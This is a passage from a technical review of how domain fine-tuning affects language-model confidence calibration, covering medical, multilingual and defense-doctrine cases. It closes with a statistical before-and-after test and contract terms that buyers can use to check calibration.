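Training can even worsen discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on unfamiliar subjects. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a supervised method for training models to state calibrated confidence. With this training alone, AUROC on unfamiliar subjects fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The best results came from following it with reinforcement learning that rewarded well-judged confidence.

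None of these experiments trained a model on a field's ordinary documents, such as textbooks, case files or manuals. Even the medical training data consisted of exam questions with an answer key. The results are therefore good evidence about the effects of supervised training on labelled questions from a field, but they don't show what continued pretraining on its documents would do.

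## When has it made calibration worse?

Developers of specialist models usually train for better answers rather than calibration, so their models show the effects of ordinary fine-tuning more realistically than the repair experiments do. The most direct comparisons are in medicine, and in two of them the specialist model was more overconfident than a general one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the medical text. Experiments on other subjects suggest that overconfidence can arise because fine-tuning keeps raising a model's confidence after its accuracy has stopped improving.

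### A medical model and the model it came from

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's general chat model, with Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical, which a laboratory at Tsinghua University made by training the Instruct model further on medical material. The laboratory's earlier medical models, described in *UltraMedical* (2024), started from the base versions of Llama 3.

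Both tasks used terms from patients' health records. In one, the model chose a term's definition from five options, and the four wrong ones were close in meaning to the right one. In the other, it decided whether a term was medical jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

| Task | Questions | Instruct, accuracy | UltraMedical, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 76.1% | 74.1% |
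| Identify jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The gap on definitions is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap on identifying jargon is not. Keng and Sun also measured ECE and found that Instruct was much better calibrated than UltraMedical on both tasks. UltraMedical was overconfident, mainly in its high-confidence answers, which a doctor or an analyst is least likely to check.

On the jargon task, when only one of the two models was wrong, UltraMedical was more confident in its errors than Instruct was. UltraMedical got 368 questions wrong that Instruct got right, and its scores for the two options on these differed by 3.04 on average, which corresponds to a confidence of about 95%. Instruct got 197 wrong that UltraMedical got right, with an average difference of 1.64, or about 84% confidence.

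In 367 of its 368 errors, UltraMedical labelled an ordinary word, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", as jargon. Keng and Sun suggest that medical training had made it respond more to the clinical setting than to the word itself. Some of these errors are debatable. Medical experts had marked every term in the source data as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education, but Keng and Sun relabelled about a quarter of the terms as ordinary words because Wiktionary gave them a similar everyday meaning. When UltraMedical labelled one of those words as jargon, its answer matched the experts' label. UltraMedical was also overconfident on the definition task, which doesn't have this problem.

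The cause may be the preference tuning rather than the medical text. According to Tsinghua C3I Lab's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, the training used 410,000 biomedical instruction examples and more than 100,000 preference examples, with methods that included DPO. DPO has made general models overconfident without any medical data. Preference tuning also raised UltraMedical's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat responses, from 20.9 to 41.2, according to the card. Keng and Sun tried to train their own version to separate the two effects, but it was not reliable enough to test.

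The same card reports a rise in score from 71.4 to 76.8 on a set of medical question-answering tests. A hospital choosing between the two models on those scores would have picked UltraMedical without learning that it was worse calibrated.

Some of the damage may be reversible. Keng and Sun split each model's output into contributions from 1,056 internal components and found that UltraMedical and Instruct relied on largely the same ones for definitions, but UltraMedical gave more weight to components that favored the answer "jargon". Adjusting the weights using 1,200 labelled examples raised UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon task from 53.1% to 56.1% but slightly lowered Instruct's. Fine-tuning had apparently exaggerated a tendency that Instruct already had, without erasing much knowledge. The analysis covers only each component's direct effect on the output, so it could have missed deeper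 changes.

### Medical papers on top of a chat model

In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) built a medical model by continuing to pretrain a chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct, on plain text. They used 3 billion tokens of research papers from PubMed Central and passed through them about one and a half times. They then gave the original and the new model ten medical tests, with three worked examples in each prompt.

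BioMistral was more accurate on eight of the ten, usually by a few points. It did slightly worse on college biology. On PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe, its accuracy fell from 72% to 38%, even though it had been trained on research papers. Averaging BioMistral's weights with those of the original chat model brought the score back up to as much as 70%, depending on the averaging method.

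These results measure accuracy, but they matter for calibration because a previously calibrated model whose accuracy fell by 34 points would be badly overconfident unless its confidence fell equally far. They also show that the damage can be confined to one type of question, since testing BioMistral only on exam questions would have shown an improvement.

### Medical images

In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,179 questions about medical images, such as chest scans, and had them state their confidence. The results are averages over three datasets.

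| Model | Medical training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | Supervised | 0.443 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | None | 0.327 | 0.56 |
| Molmo 7B | None | 0.277 | 0.52 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.256 | 0.50 |

Du and colleagues conclude from the gap between LLaVA-Med and Molmo that supervised fine-tuning on specialist data may harm calibration. But the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than medical training. LLaVA-NeXT is a closer match because it also uses a version of Mistral 7B, and its gap with LLaVA-Med is 12 points instead of 17. Even so, LLaVA-NeXT is an upgrade of the general model family that LLaVA-Med belongs to, and it may be better at reading images. Without accuracy figures next to the ECEs, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from worse answers and how much from higher confidence.

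MedVLM-R1 had the lowest ECE of the four models, so medical training doesn't always go with poor calibration. But its confidence scores didn't separate its correct answers from its wrong ones well, since all four models had AUROCs close to chance.

The researchers tried to improve calibration by warning the model that it would be punished for confident errors, challenging its answer, and having a second language model assign a new confidence figure after reading the exchange. LLaVA-Med's ECE fell to 0.262, but its AUROC rose only to 0.55. The method mostly lowered the confidence figures rather than making them better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

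The results for simpler image models are mixed. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,638 experiments on models that classify retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays by matching them to short descriptions. Models pretrained on medical images and text generally had a lower ECE than general ones. MedCLIP was a clear exception on X-rays, where BiomedCLIP, another medical model, did much better. Sharifdeen and colleagues point out that BiomedCLIP's pretraining data was far broader. The results suggest that the breadth of specialist data matters as well as its subject, but they carry over to chat models only loosely because these models don't write text.

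Anyone who plans to repair calibration after fine-tuning may not be able to choose a method from its results on a similar dataset. In the same benchmark, Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven approaches to calibration on one dataset and checked whether the ranking held on another of the same kind, such as retinal photographs from a different source. In 30 comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and no correlation was significantly positive. The best method on one dataset was no more likely than the others to be the best on the next.

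### Training on what the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the most developed explanation of why fine-tuning can harm calibration. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, they argue that the harm comes from training examples whose answers the model already knows.

If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 80%, the log loss is 0.22. Training can cut it to 0.01 by raising the probability to 99%, which changes the model's confidence but not its answer. If the probability is 10%, the loss is 2.30, and training can't reduce it much without changing the answer, so accuracy and confidence rise together.

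To test this, Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct each training question several times and labeled each one known or unknown by whether its answers were correct. They built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent known questions. They fine-tuned the model on each set and tested it on other OpenBookQA questions, on harder school science and on math.

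ECE tended to rise with the share of known questions on all three tests, while accuracy followed no regular pattern. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made calibration worse. When the model trained only on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. By step 600, its average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers, and its AUROC was 0.77. The model trained on unknown questions reached an AUROC of 0.85, so learning new facts also helped the model separate right answers from wrong ones.

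The pattern held for math questions and for medical exam questions that the researchers had converted to require free-text answers. It also held for Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and when the researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. All these models were instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether a base model would respond the same way.

The choice of training questions probably explains why log loss can cause overconfidence, even though it is a proper scoring rule and the successful repairs relied on it. A model gets most of the known questions right, so confidence near 100% is accurate for them but too high for a test on which the model gets 85% right. Steyvers and colleagues may have seen the reverse when GPT-4.1 mini, trained largely on questions it got wrong, became too cautious on an easier test. If this explanation is right, training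 calibrates a model only for tests about as difficult as its training questions.

### Why deleting the known facts is no cure

To improve calibration, Wang and colleagues tried removing known questions from the training set, but the results were inconsistent. Deleting a quarter of these questions improved calibration on the harder school science set but worsened it on OpenBookQA. They suspect that the right amount to delete depends on the dataset. Another possible reason for the inconsistency is that deletion shrinks the training set, whereas the six mixes were all the same size.

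Their alternative keeps all the data but adds a penalty for extreme confidence on the known questions only. The method treats a question as known if its loss is below a threshold, which it updates as the model learns. On five multiple-choice datasets, ordinary fine-tuning gave Llama 3 8B an ECE of 0.095 to 0.205. One version of the method reduced this to between 0.020 and 0.089, with equal or slightly higher accuracy. Applying the penalty to every question reduced accuracy, because the model learned less from the unknown ones.

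Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. After training on the free-text medical questions, ECE on law questions was 0.226 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.141 with the same version of the method. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to six other tests, using a temperature chosen to suit the medical answers, ECE rose from 0.07–0.23 to 0.34–0.59.

As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it more likely to hallucinate. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can make more errors and still be better calibrated. For example, a model that is right on 85 of 100 questions and always 97% confident has an ECE of 0.12. A model that is right on only 80 but always 80% confident makes five more errors, but its ECE is zero because its confidence matches its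 accuracy.

A developer who selects training data for calibration alone might therefore get a model that invents more facts. But Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they deleted known questions, which suggests that this tradeoff isn't inevitable. Neither finding shows what share of the training data should be new facts in a particular field.

### How much depends on the training run

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how stable the effect of fine-tuning is. The study fine-tuned six models on three tasks (translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about a passage, and grade-school math) and calculated 12 confidence scores for each model on each task, or 216 combinations. Some scores came from token probabilities and others from the agreement between several outputs.

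The paper calls its measure calibration, but it is really a measure of discrimination. The researchers discard a model's outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of those that remain. They compare the area under this curve with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

score = (area for the model − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

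A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. After fine-tuning, the score fell in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and rose in 104 (47 significantly). The paper concludes that the direction of the change can't be predicted.

That even split is misleading, because some of the 12 scores rise with confidence and others, such as entropy, fall with it. The main results don't reverse the second group, so the same change in a model can count as an improvement on one score and a deterioration on another. For BART, a small older model, the measure on the passage questions rose by 0.63 for average token probability and fell by 0.64 for average token entropy, but both changes mean that confidence became a better guide to quality.

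The results are clearer for average token probability alone, where fine-tuning improved discrimination in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, including all six on the passage questions. Four of the five declines were in math. Even these results are uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives different values for some combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B on the passage questions, the main results show a small improvement, but the appendix shows a large decline.

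The evidence that details of the training run matter is more convincing. The measure could drop by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the data to the next. Varying the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations, and in 13 when the researchers kept the number of training steps the same. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed the result. For Llama 3.1 8B on translation, the change in the measure averaged 0.09 over three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a developer who ran the training once could have seen either an improvement or a decline.

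The study also supports part of Wang and colleagues' explanation. Average token probability tended to rise with each pass through the data, whether or not the outputs improved. Between the first pass and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident in 51% of its answers to the passage questions without improving them, while only 12% of its answers improved as confidence fell. On some tasks, confidence was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data, which is a poor reason for confidence because such questions can still have unfamiliar answers.

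### Limiting the harm with label smoothing

One of the penalties that Wang and colleagues used is label smoothing, an older technique that stops training from pushing a model towards complete certainty. Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the right answer. With K options and a smoothing rate β, the targets become

right answer: 1 − β + β / K
each other answer: β / K

With four options and β = 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the right answer and 2.5% for each of the others. In next-token training, K is the size of the vocabulary, so the target for the right token is just over 90%.

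Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested label smoothing on general instruction data, not specialist text. The study is still relevant because it measured calibration in dozens of languages, including some the tuning data did not cover. In an unfamiliar language, as in an unfamiliar field, the model has had little chance to learn how often it is wrong. These are the ECEs for three base models before and after tuning on the Tülu 3 data.

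| Model | GlobalMMLU (42 languages): base, tuned, smoothed | MMLU-ProX (29 languages): base, tuned, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051, 0.185, 0.043 | 0.040, 0.100, 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041, 0.066, 0.046 | 0.150, 0.129, 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023, 0.073, 0.038 | 0.143, 0.163, 0.148 |

Ordinary tuning raised ECE in five of the six cases. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Smoothing lowered ECE in all six cases and reduced accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point, but it did not always bring ECE back to the base model's level. In fields where a model is nearly always right, a target of about 90% could also make the model underconfident.

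The exception is Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX, the harder test, where the base model was already poorly calibrated and ordinary tuning improved it.

### What separates these cases from the successes

In the successful repairs, researchers trained models on the kind of answer they later tested, such as the answer letters in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. UltraMedical, by contrast, was trained on whole responses and preferences between them, and Keng and Sun tested it on tasks that the training had not targeted. The multilingual models also became overconfident in languages that their tuning had not covered.

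The training questions also need to be about as hard for the model as the questions it will face in use. A model trained on familiar facts learns that it is nearly always right. A general mix of exam questions usually includes many that the model gets wrong, so training on it can lower the model's confidence. Training length also matters, because extra passes through the data can raise confidence after accuracy has levelled off. Most of the repairs used between 500 and 35,000 labelled examples, compared with more than 500,000 instruction and preference examples for UltraMedical.

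The starting model also affects the outcome but doesn't determine it. The chat models that Xiao and colleagues repaired were already overconfident, so they had plenty of room to improve. In the multilingual study, by contrast, four of the five increases in ECE started from a base model with an ECE of about 0.05 or less. UltraMedical started from a tuned model and still became more overconfident.

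Researchers have tested only some of these conditions in isolation. Wang and colleagues varied the share of known facts, and Huang, Lu and colleagues varied label smoothing. Researchers have mostly inferred the importance of matching the training to the test from comparisons between different models. No study has yet trained two copies of one model on the same specialist field, one with labelled questions and the other with ordinary documents, and measured the calibration of each.

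## What would doctrine or intelligence text do to calibration, and how could a buyer find out?

Any prediction about military text relies on evidence from other fields, such as medicine, math and trivia. On that evidence, ordinary training on doctrine will probably raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy justifies. Training on intelligence reports will probably teach a model the vocabulary of probability but not how to estimate probabilities. A buyer can test both predictions with several hundred questions that have known answers.

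### Doctrine is mostly familiar and sounds certain

Much US doctrine is public. Park and colleagues downloaded their training documents from open sites such as the Army Publishing Directorate's, and general models have probably seen many of them in pretraining. Qwen3-8B-Base answered 72% of the team's four-option questions correctly before any defense training. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, the share k that it knew satisfies

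k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.72

which makes k about 63%. The same calculation gives about 90% for GPT-5, which scored 92%. Both estimates are probably too high, because a model can rule out some wrong options by common sense. A third of the questions also came from defense news instead of doctrine.

Wang and colleagues found that training on facts a model already knows raises its confidence without improving its answers. If that holds for doctrine, training on manuals should harm calibration more in a frontier model than in a small one, because the frontier model already knows more of what they contain. Repeated training on the same text would add to the harm. EdgeRunner 20B's developers made ten passes through their data, so the model's confidence could have kept rising after its accuracy levelled off. But Salute-LLM's accuracy rose by 14 points, so it wasn't trained only on what it already knew.

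The wording of manuals may affect calibration as much as their content. Manuals mostly give settled instructions and don't record how often those instructions worked. Suppose every manual recommends the same procedure for a certain situation, and the procedure succeeds 70% of the time. Next-token training fits the model to the text, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that procedure a probability close to 100%. That probability is right for the question "What does doctrine prescribe?", but if the model is equally confident when asked "Will it work?", it is overconfident by nearly 30 points.

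It may not carry over. General pretraining includes a lot of military history, including many failed plans, and a model may already treat the two questions differently. Mixing general text into the defense training, as Park and colleagues did, should help preserve that difference.

### Probability words without outcomes

Intelligence reports express uncertainty, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the wording for US agencies. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), defines seven levels of probability, including "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). It uses "confidence" to mean the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment rather than its probability, and forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence.

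A model can learn to use these terms without learning to judge probabilities. Next-token training rewards it for predicting the analyst's term, and the report rarely includes the outcome, which came later. Suppose analysts call half of their judgments "almost certain" and half "likely", and are right 97% and 67% of the time, respectively. A model that makes the same judgments but assigns the terms at random will be right 82% of the time with either term, so readers can't use the term to tell which judgments are more reliable. Its reports would still have the usual mix of terms and comply with the directive's wording. But "almost certain" would overstate the model's accuracy by 15 points, and "likely" would understate it by 15.

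Imitation could still help if the analysts were good and the model learned which evidence led them to which term. The forecasters whom Mandel and Barnes studied would be excellent to copy, but not everything in the archive would be. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programs among those that used confidence language without explaining it, and describes the analysis as flawed. Next-token training gives that estimate no less weight than one that proved correct. An archive may also mix conventions. According to ODNI's page *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards date from 2007, with revisions and renewed approval in 2015 and 2023, so "likely" in an older report need not mean 55–80%.

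The directive's special meaning of "confidence" can also spoil a calibration test. Scale AI built Defense Llama to follow ODNI's style, so a tester who asks how confident it is might get "moderate confidence", meaning the sources are thin. The tester should ask for the percentage chance that the answer is right.

Classified reports are more likely than doctrine to contain facts that are new to a commercial model, although some describe events that newspapers also covered. Training on new facts could keep the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, make it invent more, or do both.

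The balance may depend on the format of the training examples. If the questions ask for details that appear only in a classified report, and the model is trained to answer without the report, it learns to supply names and numbers it had no basis for, and may then do so for units it has never read about. If each question comes with the report, the model can learn to find the answer there, and some examples can teach it to reply that the report isn't enough to answer the question.

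### The case for expecting an improvement

Defense fine-tuning could also restore calibration if the developer trains on questions with checked answers, as Xiao and colleagues did with general chat models. Doctrine suits this method because most questions about what a manual prescribes have one right answer that anyone with the manual can check. The training set would need plenty of questions that the model gets wrong, and some that the manuals don't answer.

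But better calibration on doctrine questions might not carry over to judgments about an adversary, because no manual contains those answers. One of the eight categories in Park and colleagues' test, "Analytical Assessment", resembles intelligence work in that it covers factors, indicators and uncertainties in defense news, but its answer key comes from what the article reported, not from what happened afterwards. A model could be perfectly calibrated on those questions and still be far too sure about whether an exercise is cover for an attack. Steyvers and colleagues' repair carried over only partly from exam questions to law and medicine, and forecasts about a foreign army differ even more from doctrine questions.

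To teach calibrated judgment, a developer would need past judgments paired with outcomes. Each record would contain a precise question ("Will the brigade leave the border area by March 31?"), the reporting available on the day of the judgment, and what happened. Training with log loss or the Brier score on the outcome would penalize a model for overconfidence.

Some agencies may already have enough records to repair a model's calibration. The 1,514 forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored outnumber the training examples used in some successful calibration repairs in other fields. Directive 203 makes judgments easier to score because it requires analysts to be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. It also requires regular reviews of analytic products, but it doesn't require agencies to keep a list of how their judgments turned out.

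These records are harder to use than exam questions. A correct warning can look like an error if it led to reinforcements that deterred the attack. The reporting attached to each question must also stop at the date of the judgment, or the model will learn from hindsight.

### A before-and-after test

A buyer can find out what defense fine-tuning did to a model without access to the base model. The buyer gets two versions from the vendor, from just before and just after the fine-tuning, and asks both the same three sets of questions.

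| Question set | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | What is the term for an organized movement away from the enemy? | Calibration on the subject of the training |
| General knowledge | Which river flows through Baghdad? | Whether the model has become surer of everything, or has forgotten things |
| Judgments with known outcomes | Will the parliament ratify the treaty by June 30? | Whether any improvement extends to forecasts |

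The buyer should give both versions the same prompt, instructions and reasoning mode, with web search switched off, and measure confidence the same way throughout. If the vendor withholds answer probabilities, the buyer can use stated percentages.

The buyer should write its own questions and keep them from the vendor, who might otherwise train on them. The outcomes used to score the judgments must be more recent than the training data of either version. Salute-LLM's training included ten years of defense news, for example, so it could recall the outcome of an older event instead of forecasting it. If one version declines more questions than the other, the buyer should report how often each declines and compare calibration only on questions that both answered.

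The general-knowledge and judgment sets matter because doctrine alone can give a misleading result, as in this invented example.

| Question set | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | 72% → 86% | 90% → 93% | 18 → 7 points |
| General knowledge | 80% → 79% | 88% → 92% | 8 → 13 points |
| Judgments | 62% → 62% | 84% → 91% | 22 → 29 points |

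Fine-tuning raised the model's confidence on all three sets. On doctrine, accuracy rose faster than confidence, so a buyer who tested only doctrine would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had repaired the model's calibration. To separate the effect of confidence from that of accuracy, the buyer can recalculate ECE using only the questions on which both versions gave the same answer. Accuracy on those questions is identical, so any change in ECE comes from confidence.

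Using the same questions for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. For the Brier score, the buyer calculates the change on each question i,

dᵢ = (p_after − y_after)² − (p_before − y_before)²

where p is the confidence and y the outcome, as before. A negative average means that the score improved. The standard error of that average, which is its typical random error, is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √N for N questions.

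The benefit of pairing is easiest to see with accuracy. Suppose that on 500 questions, fine-tuning corrects 60 answers and spoils 30, raising accuracy from 72% to 78%. The standard error of that six-point gain is about 1.9 points. If the buyer had given each version a different set of 500 questions, the standard error would be about 2.7 points, and the gain would be much harder to distinguish from luck.

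ECE and AUROC don't break down into one difference per question. For these metrics, the buyer can draw 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and calculate the change between versions on that sample. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the change varies by chance.

### How many questions are enough?

If a model gives n answers at confidence c and is calibrated, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

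√(c × (1 − c) / n)

| Answers at that confidence | Standard error at 90% | Standard error at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 800 | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |

Results usually fall within two standard errors of the true value. With 50 answers at 90% confidence, a calibrated model could easily score anywhere from 82% to 98%, so a score of 84% would be little evidence of overconfidence. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, so with 200 answers the range narrows to about 86–94%, and a score of 84% would be good evidence of overconfidence.

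These counts are for one confidence level, not the whole test. If a third of a model's answers come with about 90% confidence, the buyer needs 600 questions in a set to get 200 such answers. Small sets also inflate ECE, because it adds up the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so random errors don't cancel out. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 3 points with 50 answers at 90% confidence, and a little under 2 points with 200. If the set of judgments is the smallest, it may look the worst calibrated for that reason alone.

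Judgments need larger numbers for another reason, which is that related events tend to turn out the same way. Suppose a buyer has 200 judgments, ten on each of 20 crises, and the correlation between results within a crisis is 0.3. The equivalent number of independent judgments is

200 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 54

and the standard error at 90% confidence is back to about 4 points. Ten more crises would help more than a hundred more questions about the same ones.

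A precise estimate of AUROC requires enough wrong answers. If a model gets 180 of 200 questions right, there are only 20 errors to compare with the correct answers, and an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. With 100 right and 100 wrong, the standard error would be about 0.03. The questions should therefore be hard enough that both versions get a good share of them wrong.

### Open models as stand-ins

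The test can't show how much the vendor's original tuning reduced calibration, or whether defense training would have worked better on the base model. A buyer can get a rough answer to both questions from open model families. Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 have public intermediate versions as well as finished models, so a buyer can run its own three question sets on every version.

If the buyer has the defense training data, it can also apply the same fine-tuning to the open base version and the finished version, then compare their calibration. It could train two more copies, one on the manuals and one on checked questions drawn from them, to make a comparison missing from the published research. A small team can afford to train models of this size, and they can run on a closed network.

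The results may not transfer to a commercial model. Huang and colleagues found that even open model families of similar size differ greatly in how much calibration they lose. Vendors also keep their preference data and reward models secret, and these may cause most of the loss.

A frontier model has probably also learned more of the doctrine already than a small open model, so the same manuals would repeat more of what it has learned. Testing the open stand-in could therefore make defense training look safer than it is.

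A buyer can partly check the comparison by testing the finished open model and the vendor's model on the buyer's own questions. If their reliability diagrams look very different, the open family is a poor stand-in, but the base versions could still differ even if the diagrams look alike. The open family is therefore better for predicting the direction of a change than for calculating a correction.

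### What a contract could ask for

Most of what a buyer needs is cheap for a vendor to provide but hard to get after the contract is signed. A contract could ask for:

- the name and version of the starting model, and whether it was a base or a tuned model
- the order of the training steps, the number of passes through the data, and whether anyone filtered out answers such as "I don't know"
- access to the version from just before the defense fine-tuning, with the same settings, for as long as testing takes
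- an API that returns answer probabilities, or at least one that allows repeated sampling
- ECE, Brier score and AUROC on the buyer's own questions, with the confidence and correctness of every answer so that the buyer can check the calculation
- the same results after every model update and for any compressed version that troops will use
- a run of the vendor's base model on the buyer's unclassified questions, with only the scores handed over

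The last request avoids the usual objection to releasing a base model, since the weights stay with the vendor. A buyer that sets a target for ECE should also require a minimum AUROC, so that a vendor can't meet the target by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy.

### Does government guidance ask for calibration?

Public descriptions of the newest US requirements mention testing but not calibration. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The framework is due by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, so there may still be time to include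 calibration.

Two other sections cover intelligence agencies. Lawfare reports that Section 6602 makes each agency track eight qualities of its AI systems, including efficacy and trustworthiness, and that Section 6603 calls for risk-based testing standards. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* describes the section as covering publicly available models hosted in classified environments, the way many agencies would use a commercial model. Calibration results would be good evidence of trustworthiness, but an agency could probably satisfy this wording with accuracy figures instead.

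In its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". It advises testers to measure worst-case performance separately from average performance, and to find out which tasks a model is reliable for. It also recommends model cards, documents in which developers list a model's intended uses and known shortcomings. A calibration result for each type of question would fit on such a card.

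*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a newer memo on purchasing, which the department's contracting office sent to acquisition leaders in October about President Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives. The July 2025 executive order that introduced those principles requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This requirement is weaker than calibration, because a model could comply by hedging every answer.

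In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense proposed a firmer rule, under which every benchmark result and major leaderboard would include a calibration score and reviewers would treat a missing one as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. They argued that the methods for measuring calibration are ready and that the obstacle is convention. The standard scores need only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer, and most benchmarks in use already supply both.

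Part of their argument concerns systems in which no person reads the output. When one model plans, another searches and a third acts, confidence determines whether the system goes ahead or stops to ask, and an overconfident error at one step passes into the next. Developers also use models to grade answers or write training data, as all of the recent defense projects did in some form. If such a model is overconfident, its mistakes pass into the scores and the next model's training data.

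This position paper reports no new experiments, so it doesn't show that publishing calibration scores would lead developers to improve them. Its proposals also apply mainly to short answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that researchers haven't settled what confidence and correctness mean for free-form text, such as intelligence reports. Until they do, a buyer could have the model split each report into claims that can be checked later and give each a probability, then score the probabilities once the claims are checked.
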